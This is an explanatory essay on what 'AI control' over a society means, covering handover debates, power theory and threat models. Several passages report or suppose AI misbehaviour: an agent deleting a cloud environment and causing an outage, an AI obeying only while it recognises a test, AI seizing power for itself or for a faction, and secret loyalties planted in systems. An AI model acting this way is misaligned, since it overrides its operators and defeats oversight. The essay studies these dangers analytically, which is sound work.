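# What "AI control" over a society means: scope, totality and the delegation of authority

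## What the phrase means and why it is disputed

"AI control" can mean two opposite things. Engineers mostly use it to mean people controlling AI, through monitoring, restrictions and the means to shut a system down. It can also mean AI systems controlling people and the institutions they live under, such as courts, ministries, armies, firms and markets. Control in this second sense is as much a subject for political theory, law and economics as for computer science.

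By late 2026, the companies building the most capable AI systems were openly arguing about AI control over a society. The dispute was over whether people should let superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task, make decisions that people now make themselves. Executives, employees, journalists and essayists all took part. They often used "power", "authority", "control", "agency" and "free will" interchangeably, which caused much of the apparent disagreement.

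### Power, influence, authority and control

A rowdy classroom shows how authority, influence, power and control differ. The supply teacher has *authority*, a recognised right to decide for others, here over what thirty pupils do for an hour. The pupils don't dispute that right, but they don't do the work either. One popular girl has *influence*: by suggestion or example she changes what the others choose to do, though she has no right to decide for them and no way to force them. A boy at the back has *power*, the ability to secure outcomes one favours, including against resistance, because he can pull the fire alarm and end the lesson whatever anybody else wants. But he can't steer what happens in the playground afterwards. *Control* is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which takes more than a single successful act. The regular teacher has it, since she tells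 the class that they will finish the chapter by noon and most weeks they do, but nobody has it on the supply teacher's day.

A chatbot that millions of people consult before they vote has influence. An AI system that can switch off a power grid has power. A program appointed by statute to rule on parking appeals would have authority, even if the city could not enforce its rulings. None of these yet amounts to "AI control", although a newspaper could use the phrase for any of them.

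Authority and power can also separate at the scale of a state. In *Introducing Intelligence Age* (2026), Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now heads a team called Strategic Futures at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, writes that rulers have always needed soldiers and police to apply force, officials to administer, and taxpayers to fund the rest. All of them were human beings, and in large enough numbers they could refuse. If machines do the policing, software runs the bureaucracy and the state draws its revenue from data centres, rulers may no longer need that cooperation. People could then be well on their way to disempowerment while they go on voting as before. They would keep their authority but lose the power that made anyone respect it. Ball presents this as a forecast, but the conceptual point doesn't depend on the forecast, because a constitution can name the people as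 the ones who decide while they decide very little. The one who gains power in this scenario might well be a human ruler, with AI as the instrument.

### Takeover, handover and successionism

A *takeover* happens against human will. In the basic version given by *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar, 2025), humanity develops superhuman AI, the AI is power-seeking and misaligned (its aims are not the ones its makers intended), and it seizes power for itself. The paper also describes a variant in which a small group controls the AI and it seizes power for them, which is a coup. A citizen might see no difference, since the same machines would be doing the enforcing, but only the coup leaves any people in charge.

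In a *handover*, control passes to AI "gently, and by choice", unlike in the machine revolt of the Terminator films (Parekh (2026), *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*). In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) describes a humanity that survives but entrusts the direction of its future to AI, and reports how casually people at the AI companies speak of this. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, uses a stricter definition, in which a single all-powerful AI has ultimate control over where the species goes.

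Teslo starts from a defence of handover, *Against Against Handover*, an October 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander. He describes five arrangements, and Teslo tentatively reads him as favouring the last, which he titles "God". In it, people build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it is fully aligned, and then "let it choose its own direction for itself and for humanity". Handover on this account differs from a takeover because people first test the AI and then grant it authority. Teslo cannot see how anyone would establish that such a system was benevolent, or where the consent of most of humanity comes in. The question of consent also affects the definition of handover, because "by choice" does not specify whose choice. If the staff of one company made it, everybody else would experience something very like a takeover.

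*Successionism* is the view that AI should inherit the world from us. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, quotes the journalist Sigal Samuel's definition from Vox. Under this definition, successionists regard AI as humanity's rightful heir and perhaps its moral superior, think it wrong to restrain AI or even to align it with human values, and would give it the world even if that meant human extinction. They accept AI ruling in place of people, whereas those who favour handover want it to rule on people's behalf. Teslo distinguishes the two camps for this reason and thinks successionists are few, though she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humanity to disappear if something better followed.

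Torres thinks the label "AI successionism" does harm. Many people in Silicon Valley want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species but reject AI successionism, because they want the posthumans to be transformed versions of themselves, with minds merged into machines or uploaded to them. Reserving the word "successionism" for those who favour AI makes these people look like humanity's defenders. An uploaded person would be software, so whether government by uploaded people would count as AI control or human control depends on what one thinks an upload is.

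These three words do not cover every route to AI control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the New York Times on 18 November that control could pass to AI by accident or by design, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). An accident involves no seizure and no decision. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears something similar: that within five to twenty years people will no longer understand finance, politics or science, and the systems that run the world will have passed beyond them without anyone handing over control.

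### The dispute of November 2026

The argument had been developing since October, when Ball gave a lecture at Harvard that he later published as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports the argument. Ball said that people in the industry mostly take it as settled that AI will surpass human intelligence and run more and more of the world's companies and governing bodies. "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," he said, not because they approve of it. Ball said he despised this consensus. As evidence against inevitability, he argued that an adherent who had heard a description of today's systems five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness than there is. He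 granted that he could be wrong, and that if autonomous AI companies began to outcompete human ones, many basic tenets of liberalism might have to be abandoned.

Ball described a prediction that AI will end up in charge. Reporters soon confused this prediction with a recommendation that AI should be in charge and with a plan to put it there.

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported that it is common at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, to think people ought to cede "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Mills wrote that some employees had come to agree that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority rather than fight to retain control. She attributed to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and others the argument that once AI demonstrably cures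 diseases or prevents disasters better than any person, refusing it control becomes irrational or even unethical, much as it would make little sense for people to keep driving once self-driving cars are safer. Critics replied that this was a slippery slope to forfeiting free will.

Within a few paragraphs, what people might give up is described as decision-making power, authority, control, agency and free will. These are different losses. A passenger in a self-driving car has given up control of the steering, but she still has authority over where the car goes, and her free will is unaffected.

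Amodei answered the same day. According to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender free will, and said that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Society, he wrote, should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He compared the question with the old argument about autocracy, saying that a central ruler might decide faster but that this would still not justify giving up self-government. His argument is about who has the right to decide, regardless of who decides better. Mills had quoted an earlier remark by Amodei that there will be many cases where people want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Mills had also quoted Amodei's list of fields, including safety-critical decisions, in which he would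 prefer to let AI decide.

Amodei's main complaint was that the reporting blurred the distinction between AI governing society and AI completing a particular task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. This distinction explains how someone can consistently welcome a great deal of automation and still oppose rule by machines. It settles the easy cases but leaves some hard ones unresolved. A program that assesses every claim for disability benefit in a country completes a task from beginning to end, thousands of times a day, and the people whose claims it refuses would be right to say that it governs them. Amodei's own qualifications suggest that the distinction is not enough on its own, since he would slow or stop some deployments that are plainly tasks, for instance where AI develops the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision.

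An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. That training is relevant to AI takeover, but it doesn't settle how much people should choose to delegate to a system that behaves well, which is what the employees in the story were discussing.

The rival executives were no more precise. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman said that he wanted people to have "the agency over the future", and at a New York Times event he called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". Amodei could agree with all of this, and Castro observes that the divide may be narrower in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Amodei went further and accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning".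 He said they talk about human control and agency without substantially changing what they build. He has a competitor's interest in saying so, as they have in accusing him. Readers can at least check the charge against the statements quoted here, in which neither Wang nor Altman names a product that a company would have to withdraw.

Not everyone accepted the denial. Williams holds that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. He also cites Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover, though that figure could change greatly depending on which kind of handover is meant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes handover, checked the denial against Amodei's record and found it consistent with his other public statements (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*).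 Both could be right, because a chief executive's public statements can differ from the views of the people around him.

OpenAI set out its own position on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It presents human control as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that the limits could loosen as safeguards improve and human abilities grow, and that the signatories would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. Even if alignment succeeds perfectly, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

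This disagreement with Alexander is about more than vocabulary. He thinks people can entrust the world to an AI once they have satisfied themselves that it is fully aligned. Altman and Brockman think a perfectly aligned AI might do everything people would wish and still leave them unable to steer. Whether that would be a loss depends on whether one values control for its results or for its own sake.

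Mowshowitz made the simplest objection to this framing. Mills had presented the surrender of "some decision-making power" as the contested idea. Mowshowitz replied that of course AI will have some, and asked what she thought his Claude Code session was doing at that moment. Claude Code is an Anthropic tool that writes and runs software on a user's instructions, making many small choices along the way. He is right that if any transfer of decisions counts as handover, handover has already happened and nobody is against it. Critics can still argue that small transfers lead to large ones, but that is a causal claim and needs its own evidence. Mowshowitz does not think a large handover would be harmless. But apart from not building superintelligence at all, he knows of no plan that avoids one without being at least as bad, and he thinks most of the companies know this and have no better answer.

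### What a claim of AI control has to specify

Mowshowitz's coding session and Alexander's "God" both put decisions in the hands of an AI, and they have almost nothing else in common. Anyone who says that AI controls a society, or will, or should, therefore owes answers to seven questions:

- Who has the control: the AI, the people who own or instruct it, or no one?
- By what means does it work: advice that people follow, official decisions, force?
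- On what terms did the controller get it, if anyone set terms?
- Over what does it extend?
- How completely, or who can still overrule it?
- For how long, and can people take it back?
- By what right?

These questions are easy to answer for the coding session. Mowshowitz gives instructions, and the software writes and runs code on his project to carry them out. He can throw the work away or close the session when he likes, and the software's only right to act is his permission. Alexander imagines giving his godlike AI a one-line prompt, "please arrange the world as you see fit". This gives the AI control over everything but leaves almost entirely open how long that control lasts and who could overrule it. Among the opponents of handover, Wang rejected a handover "of society" and Altman asked for agency over "the future", but neither, in those remarks, named a decision that people must keep.

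## What it takes to be in control of something

Whether an AI controls a benefits office, a city or a country depends partly on what it takes to control anything. Some theorists define control as one party getting another to do something, and others as a party's ability to set its own goals and reach them. Both ideas came up in November 2026. Wang's "handover of society" suggests a ruler and the ruled, while Altman's "agency over the future" is closer to the ability to set and reach goals.

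### Power over other people

In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, the sociologist Max Weber (1922) defined power as the chance that one party to a social relationship can carry out its will despite resistance, whatever that chance rests on. He thought this definition too broad for precise work, since almost any personal quality or circumstance can put someone in a position to prevail. So he added a narrower term, *Herrschaft*, translated as "imperative control", for the probability that a given group of people will obey a command with a specific content. A big bank that can force other banks into a cartel has power over them, but it has imperative control only if its managers can give the others orders and expect obedience whatever the orders contain. Software that only advises may have a good deal of power, but even if the staff follow every recommendation, it has no imperative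 control because it issues no commands.

Robert Dahl (1957), in *The Concept of Power*, proposed measuring A's power over B by the extent to which A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". He imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say that he had power over them, because they would have done so anyway. A policeman who diverts traffic from its usual course does have power over the drivers.

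Dahl also thought it uninformative to say merely that the President has power over Congress. A fuller statement would give the *base* of the power, meaning the resources the President can draw on, such as patronage and the veto. It would give the *means* by which he uses them, perhaps a promise or a threat, and the *scope*, which is the set of things he can get Congress to do. Finally it would give the *amount*, which Dahl defined as a difference between two probabilities:

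M = P(B does x, if A acts) − P(B does x, if A does not act)

If the Senate has a 0.4 chance of raising taxes after the President appeals for it on television, and a 0.1 chance otherwise, then M is the difference, 0.3. The highest possible value is 1, where B always does x when A acts and never does it otherwise. At 0, A's act makes no difference. Dahl called values below 0 negative power. A father has negative power if asking his son to stay home and mow the lawn reliably makes the boy go swimming when he would otherwise have stayed in. Dahl confined the idea to relations among human beings, and he used "power", "influence" and "control" interchangeably when it was convenient. Applying M to software extends his idea, but M can be calculated in the same way.

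Suppose that an AI system recommends payment or refusal for each disability benefit claim an office receives, and a caseworker decides. The base of the system's power is whatever inclines staff to follow it, such as a good record, a heavy workload, or perhaps a rule that caseworkers must give written reasons for departing from a recommendation. The means is the recommendation on the screen, and the scope is the caseworkers' decisions to pay or refuse. Suppose caseworkers refuse 90 per cent of claims when the system recommends refusal. Managers then hide the recommendation on a random half of such claims, and caseworkers refuse 30 per cent of those. M is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, or 600 extra refusals per 1,000 claims that the system marks for refusal.

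Staff in a neighbouring office, which gets more hopeless claims, refuse 95 per cent with the advice and 92 per cent without it, so M there is 0.03. An inspector who counted only how often staff agreed with the machine would make a serious mistake, concluding that the neighbouring office was the more dependent of the two.

Dahl met a version of this problem when he and two colleagues tried to rank thirty-four American senators by influence. They had no systematic record of what each senator had done before a vote, so they used the votes. By that method, a senator with no influence who always guessed which way the majority would go, and voted with it, would rank at the top. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. An advisory system may also be a chameleon if its makers trained it on past decisions to predict what the staff would decide. It would even pass another of Dahl's tests, that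 the powerful party must act before the other responds, because its prediction comes before the staff's decision. But an office can switch the advice off at random to see whether the staff decide differently without it, an experiment that no researcher could run on the Senate.

### What the measure misses

Each value of M describes one kind of response by one set of people, and Dahl saw no way to add these values up. He could get ten students to an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could keep about half the students who parked near his office within the time limit. Dahl thought nobody could say whether he or the police had more power without first deciding to treat the two cases as comparable. An AI's power "over society" would likewise have to be measured separately for benefit claims, parking, votes and so on, and somebody would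 then have to decide how to weigh the results. In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) adds that tiny effects on many people can matter when combined. In an evenly divided electorate, someone who can shift each voter by a fraction of a per cent has little power over any one voter but perhaps a great deal over the result.

M also measures only what B does. In the benefits office, the caseworkers change their behaviour, but the claimant does nothing differently and doesn't get the money. Lazar counts a direct effect on someone's prospects as an exercise of power in its own right, which seems correct here because the claimant has the most to lose.

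Unused power raises a different problem. Suppose the system can also lock any caseworker out of the files, because the ministry has enabled it to, but has never done so. Weber's definition easily covers this power because it concerns what someone is in a position to do. Dahl's covers it in principle, as a pair of conditional probabilities, but the office has no past cases from which to estimate them.

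Anticipation is a worse problem because it makes M inaccurate. Suppose the caseworkers learn that the system reports unusually generous staff to the auditors, and they start refusing doubtful claims before any recommendation appears. Refusals now run at 90 per cent with or without the advice, so M is zero, although the system's power over the office has grown. David Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, recalls that the political scientist Carl Friedrich described this "rule of anticipated reactions" in 1937. In 1976 Dahl made such cases easier to cover by revising his definition to depend on whether A's preferences lead to a change in B's behaviour. Baldwin, who defends Dahl against critics who found his concept too narrow, regards this as the only important revision. For the benefits office, the revised test would be to reset the system to favour leniency, tell the staff, and see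 whether they refused fewer of the claims it had not yet assessed.

Suppose, finally, that the figure of 0.6 comes from a coding error that makes the software treat a missing postcode as a sign of fraud. No minister, manager or programmer wanted those refusals. Baldwin argues that in ordinary speech, to "get" someone to do something implies a purpose, so this case would not count as power. But Dahl states that M does not depend on what A intends, so on M the faulty software has exactly as much power as before. Whichever of them is right about the word "power", it would be odd to say that anyone was *in control* of the refusals.

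In *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, William Riker (1964) describes an idea that comes closer to control, in which people control the future only to the degree that their own actions can narrow the range of outcomes. The coding error also narrows the range, towards refusal, but it falls short of control because nobody chose that outcome.

### Control as setting and reaching goals

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, include that choice in their definition of being in control, which is setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them. The regular teacher whose class finishes the chapter by noon meets this definition. Chin and colleagues also require that the goals would not come about anyway, so nobody is in control of the sunrise, however dependable it is. Someone whose goal is to win the lottery honestly isn't in control even if they win, because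 they can't win reliably. A person can also lack control without anyone resisting them. For example, a farmer with a good harvest still goes hungry if he cannot cook.

Something can therefore have power over others without control over goals, as the faulty benefits software does. Control over goals also doesn't require power over others, since a hermit can keep himself fed. In a society the two overlap a great deal, because most large goals depend on what other people do.

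Some social theorists doubt that anyone controls a society. Chin and colleagues discuss two, Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can disturb a political system but never command it, and who recommend "attunement" to its own logic instead. Chin and colleagues reply that watching how a system responds, and shaping its conditions accordingly, already counts as control under their definition. This is reasonable, but it commits them to a demanding standard of evidence. A government that merely nudges its economy is in control only if it gets the results it intended most of the time.

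Here, the *entity* is whatever sets the goals, and the *system* is whatever the entity uses to reach them. A person who wants an office at 20 degrees is an entity, and the thermostat is part of the system because it sets no goals of its own. The two can overlap. A teacher, for example, sets goals for a class and is also a large part of how the class reaches them.

### Four requirements and a city's water

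Chin and colleagues list four requirements for control, and one invented case can illustrate them all. A city council puts an AI in charge of the water supply. The council sets the targets: safe water, adequate pressure at every tap, reservoirs at least 40 per cent full at the end of summer, and an energy bill below a fixed sum. The AI reads the gauges and runs the pumps and valves day and night without asking anybody.

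**Setting and re-setting goals.** Goals form a hierarchy, with ideals at the top, followed by strategic goals, tactical goals, and operational goals, which are procedural and easy to check. An entity in control has to keep setting goals as things change and drop those that no longer help. A tourist in heavy traffic on the way to the airport can save the holiday by trying another road or booking a later flight, but may lose it by insisting on the original road. The water AI often sets and drops goals at the operational level. It might aim to fill the eastern reservoir by six in the morning, then abandon that aim when a main bursts at four. It has no such authority over strategic goals. The council decides whether the city should stop people watering their gardens to leave more water in the river. The AI also may not give up the energy target to save the reservoir target when a dry August has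 made it impossible to meet both.

To reach a goal, a system has to sense its surroundings, decide what to do and intervene, in a loop where each round of sensing also picks up the effects of the last intervention. Deciding requires a model of whatever the system acts on, good enough to predict the effects of its own actions. Otherwise the loop can defeat itself, like a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker. The AI that runs the water network has the whole loop for the pipes, with pressure gauges, a model of the network, and pumps that respond within seconds. If a gauge on a hilltop estate stuck at its normal reading, the taps there could run dry without the AI responding. The AI's loop is much weaker for the people who use the water. It can meter what they use but cannot make them use less, because the council controls prices and hosepipe bans. The council has its own loop, but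 it is slow and coarse, and most of its sensing consists of reading the AI's reports.

**Requisite variety.** A loop can run perfectly and still be too weak for the job, as when the heating in an office senses the cold, switches on and cannot keep up with a blizzard. Chin and colleagues take the general principle from Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and *variety*, in Ashby's use, is the number of different states or actions available. He derived his law from a game. One player makes a move, which stands for a disturbance. The other sees it and replies, and a table that neither can alter gives the outcome. In the city, demand for water makes the opening move and the AI replies with a pump speed:

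| Demand | Pumps slow | Pumps medium | Pumps fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | right pressure | high | very high |
| Normal | low | right pressure | high |
| High | very low | low | right pressure |

With all three speeds, the AI can match every level of demand and keep the pressure right. If the fast setting breaks, high demand means low pressure whatever the AI does, and it can no longer hold the city to fewer than two different outcomes. With only one speed there will be three. The reason is that no column contains the same outcome twice, so giving the same reply to two different disturbances must produce two different results. From this Ashby proved that the number of outcomes cannot fall below the number of disturbances divided by the number of replies. On a logarithmic scale the division becomes a subtraction:

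V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(replies)

Sixteen kinds of trouble and four replies leave at least four outcomes, or, in bits, 4 − 2 = 2.

Ashby insisted that his law of requisite variety does not rest on experiment and that no new device could overturn it, because it concerns which arrangements are possible in a table. This limits what intelligence alone can do. A cleverer AI would choose better among its responses, and might find some that nobody had noticed, but if its only control is a pump with three speeds, it cannot do better than those speeds allow. Ashby applied the same reasoning to dictators, writing that Hitler's control over Germany, though commonly called total, amounted by the law to "just 1 man-power, and no more". One man can take in and respond to only so much, and the rest depends on other people. A system running in thousands of copies would not be limited to what one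 person can handle, but the law would still apply to it.

A controller can have less variety than the disturbances it faces, because buffering absorbs some of that variety without any response. People often overlook this when they state the law. Heylighen and Joslyn's *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on Principia Cybernetica Web, allows for buffering by subtracting a further term, K. A bacterium finds food and avoids poison in a complicated world with only two actions, speeding up its random movements and slowing them down. The city's water tower acts as a buffer by evening out the morning rush while the pumps carry on as before.

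Capacity that a system will not use does not count either. Chin and colleagues distinguish *intrinsic* variety, what a system can do, from *effective* variety, what it will do, and it is the effective variety that has to match the disturbances. The AI could get most of the city through a drought by cutting off one district at a time. If the council forbids this, the valves are still there but no longer add to the AI's control.

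**Aligned sub-goals.** Large systems contain parts that pursue goals of their own. Chin and colleagues call two goals *aligned* if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, and *misaligned* if pursuing one puts the other at risk. Goals need to be aligned only where they affect each other. A delivery company need not care that its driver wants to learn the guitar, provided he does it outside working hours. But paying him a bonus for every barcode he scans at an address puts deliveries at risk, because he can scan a parcel and keep it.

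The same can happen with the water. The council wants less leakage, and the AI estimates leakage from the flow at night. It can lower that estimate by reducing the water pressure at night, which leaves people on the top floors with a trickle. The repair crews, unlike the pumps, have aims of their own. The AI can send a crew to a burst main, but it cannot rewrite the crew's contracts or make them hurry, so its control over repairs is limited by their willingness to turn out.

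Aligning the parts more tightly usually reduces variety. Each rule that keeps the AI from surprising the council also removes a response that might be needed when things go wrong. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which keeping control of a higher goal can mean giving up control of lower ones. For instance, managers who dictate every step to their researchers may get fewer solutions from them.

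### Levels of control, and whose control it is

For that reason, Chin and colleagues hold that control comes in levels. The delivery company doesn't control how its driver takes a corner, and it doesn't need to if the parcels arrive on time. A failure at a low level may or may not spread upwards. By their account, the *Titanic* would have stayed afloat with four ruptured compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, the passengers would probably have reached New York, so they could have achieved their highest goal, staying alive, despite losing the ship.

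Control is also relative to a party. When a driver steals the truck and everything in it, he controls where the goods go and the company does not. People can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it. Several answers to "who controls the water?" can be true at once. The AI controls the pressure in the pipes, and the councillors, who could not run the pumps themselves, do not. The council controls how much water the city stores for a dry year, as long as the AI meets the target. A tenant on the top floor may control neither.

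### Whether a system that never sets its final goals can be in control

A final goal is one that a party pursues for its own sake. The water AI chose none of its final goals. An essay from the Internet Governance Project, a group of scholars who study internet policy, holds that this is true of every machine, and that a machine therefore cannot be in control, because people decide what tasks AI performs. A guided missile follows the target its user chose, and even a weapon that selects and kills without an operator works from a target profile that people wrote. The essay accepts that control in a society is mostly spread among many actors through prices, laws and institutions, with public policy as an indirect correction. But it treats AI as human intelligence working through those arrangements. It argues that machines have no purposes of their own because only living things can value anything,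 and that greater intelligence would not change this.

Ashby's account gives this view some support. He distinguishes a controller, who picks the target, from a regulator, which obeys the controller and reaches the target despite disturbances. If the regulator is perfect, the controller has complete control over the outcome. On this reading, the council has more control when the AI runs the water better.

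Chin and colleagues are more open to the opposite answer. They count anything that can set goals as an entity, whether or not it is conscious. This includes companies and fields of research, whose goals observers infer from what they do. Chin and colleagues treat AI with little autonomy as only a system, but think that more autonomous agents may also be entities. In December 2025 an AI agent called Kiro deleted and rewrote a whole environment in Amazon's cloud service, causing an outage of more than thirteen hours. Chin and colleagues interpret this as an agent resetting some of the company's goals. On that interpretation, the incident shows that an agent can adopt consequential goals its operators never chose, but it hardly shows an AI in control, since setting a goal is only part of what control requires.

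People don't choose all their final goals either. Chin and colleagues note that human decisions rest on beliefs and values that perhaps nobody consciously chose. Most employees work towards goals that someone else has set, and this doesn't stop them from being in control of things at work.

A formal distinction from Chin and colleagues resolves part of the disagreement. An entity is *in control*, without qualification, if it can set its own goals and choose its own systems, and picks only plausible goals and systems that can reliably achieve them. It is *in control of a particular goal* if that goal is plausible and it has a system available that can reliably achieve it. The AI can therefore be in control of the pressure in the pipes without being in control in the unqualified sense. The Internet Governance Project's argument about values concerns unqualified control, so even if it is entirely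 correct, it doesn't show that the AI lacks control of the pressure.

It is harder to say how much the council decides by setting the final goals. "Adequate pressure" can mean several things in a drought. If the council only tells the AI to supply the city well, the AI has to decide almost everything that residents would argue about. Ashby's result also depends on the regulator obeying. Lazar suggests that a computing system may hold power itself, and not merely serve as a tool, if it acts on what it has learned at a speed and scale that the people who run it cannot effectively control.

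The councillors could test whether they are still in control by changing a target. If they lower the reservoir target from 40 to 30 per cent and the AI starts to plan for the lower level, they still control how much the city stores. If the AI's plans do not change, or if the councillors cannot find out whether they have, they may have kept only the right to set the target.

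## Who holds the control: the AI, the people behind it, or no one

Suppose the councillors lower the reservoir target to 30 per cent and the AI goes on planning for 40. They have lost control of how much water the city stores, and they would want to know who has it. The AI may put an aim of its own, such as keeping the reservoirs full, above the council's orders. The mayor may have told the supplier to make it ignore the council. Or the cause may lie outside the water system, at the insurer and the treasury, where nobody has any view about reservoirs. Perhaps the insurer's software raises the city's premium when storage falls below 40 per cent, and the treasurer's software rejects any plan that raises the premium, so the water AI cannot get a lower level approved.

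People call all of these "AI control", but in one case the AI holds the control, in another the mayor does, and in another no one does. The remedies also differ. Retraining the AI won't help if the mayor can have the retraining reversed, and removing the mayor won't lower the premium.

### An AI that steers by its own aims

The Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will acquire great power, and asks whether people would then lose theirs. Bales shows that this doesn't follow automatically, because "power" has two senses. *Power-over* is roughly power over other people, as Dahl defined it, while *power-to* is the capacity to do a wide range of things. A researcher who cures cancer and grows rich from it gains power-to, and so do the patients. People usually expect AI systems to seek power because money,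 energy and computers help with almost any goal, which is a reason to seek power-to. An AI could therefore gain a great deal of power-to without anyone losing power, so Bales has to specify what people might lose.

People under an AI's control might suffer *domination*, which is being under someone's illegitimate power. An AI would dominate people if it made them build its data centres by threatening to cut off their electricity. A good basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but she doesn't dominate the players, because they consent and she does it for their benefit. Some philosophers hold that just having the power to coerce people is domination, but Bales concentrates on cases where the AI uses that power.

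*Incapacitation* means losing the power to make a good life, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. An AI could cause it by taking the land and energy people depend on, without giving anyone an order.

*Disenfranchisement* is humanity's loss of influence over the course of civilisation. Bales imagines people keeping most of the Earth's resources and flourishing there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. People would run their own affairs on Earth but have no say in what happens elsewhere.

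Bales keeps these losses apart because each can happen without the others. The people in the galaxy case are disenfranchised but live well, and an AI that takes farmland and ignores the farmers incapacitates them without ruling them. The losses also have different causes. Domination depends on what he calls a Goldilocks zone, in which an AI is capable enough to overpower people but still has a use for their labour or something to fear from them. Even then, it might do better by paying people than by forcing them, as nations often prefer trade to war. Incapacitation can happen outside this zone, since an AI with no interest in people might still want their land.

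Whether an AI has reason to take over also depends on the scope of its goals. A trading system that only has to advise on one purchase within the next minute has little reason to take over anything, while one that has to make as much money as possible, for ever and by any means, might have reason to acquire every resource there is. Bales is sceptical of takeover because he thinks the case for expecting AIs to have such open-ended goals is speculative.

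Evidence that an AI was steering a society by its own aims would have to rule out both someone secretly controlling it and a simple fault. In the city, the council, the mayor and the supplier could each tell the AI to plan for 30 per cent. If it obeys none of them, and a rival company's AI with the same gauges and insurer immediately plans for 30 per cent, the cause lies in the original system. That cause could still be a bug. But if the council blocks one way of keeping the reservoirs full and the AI finds another, it is behaving as though it has a goal. An AI that recognised the test might obey until the test ended, so obeying would prove less than disobeying.

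### AI as the instrument of a ruler, company or faction

Under Bales's definition, a dictator who ruled through AI would not have disenfranchised humanity, because a human would still set its course. Stead and Hobbs (2026) cover this case in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, which sets three conditions for such concentration. First, AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power, which may be economic, political or military power, or power over what people know and believe. Second, the actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. Third, the disempowerment must become structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

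They describe several ways to acquire the power. One laboratory might pull ahead because its AI speeds up its own improvement, or somebody might hack a system, seize it, or make it loyal to a particular person or group. Controlling hardware is another way. In the first quarter of 2026 Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. An actor can also combine AI that anyone could buy with something others lack, such as a secret police.

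The hardware figures show that a few companies are in a position to acquire power, but not that any of them is disempowering a majority, and the three cloud companies compete with one another. The definition would exclude a regime that used AI to crush a minority while most people approved, although the minority would certainly be under somebody's control.

The argument that AI could make such a regime possible starts from Ball's point that rulers depend on soldiers, officials and taxpayers. In their 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar apply it to the seizure of power. A plotter needs troops who will fire, or at least stand aside, and officials who will keep the ministries running, and any of them can refuse or reveal the plot. If AI systems can do the fighting and the administration, the plotter needs far fewer accomplices, and perhaps none. A head of state could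 staff the army and the civil service with AI that is openly loyal to one person. Someone inside an AI company could plant a secret loyalty in systems that other people then buy and trust. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning and breaking into computers. Stead and Hobbs extend the point to companies, whose leaders have depended on boards and senior executives much as heads of state have depended on generals.

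Such a ruler would still need the AI to cooperate. If the AI stopped obeying after the last human officers had gone, the ruler would have nobody to send against it, and control would pass to the AI or to no one.

One way to measure how much a leader still depends on human cooperation is to count the people who could stop an order by refusing to carry it out. Suppose a president orders an end to pension payments in a province that voted against her. She depends on officials if forty of them have to act and a dozen could each block the order, but not if the order goes straight from her telephone to the payment system. A secret loyalty is harder to detect, because the system obeys its official owner until the person it is secretly loyal to makes use of it. Years without an incident are therefore weak evidence that no such loyalty exists, and auditors would have to examine how the system was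 trained and who could have interfered.

### Many systems that nobody steers

Chin and colleagues give an example in which people lose control and neither an AI nor a dictator gains it. An AI system monitors a border with an untrusted neighbour but makes too many mistakes to be reliable. The government replaces it with battle-ready troops while engineers repair it. The neighbour takes this for aggression, and the two countries end up in a war that neither wanted, over a fault the engineers could have fixed.

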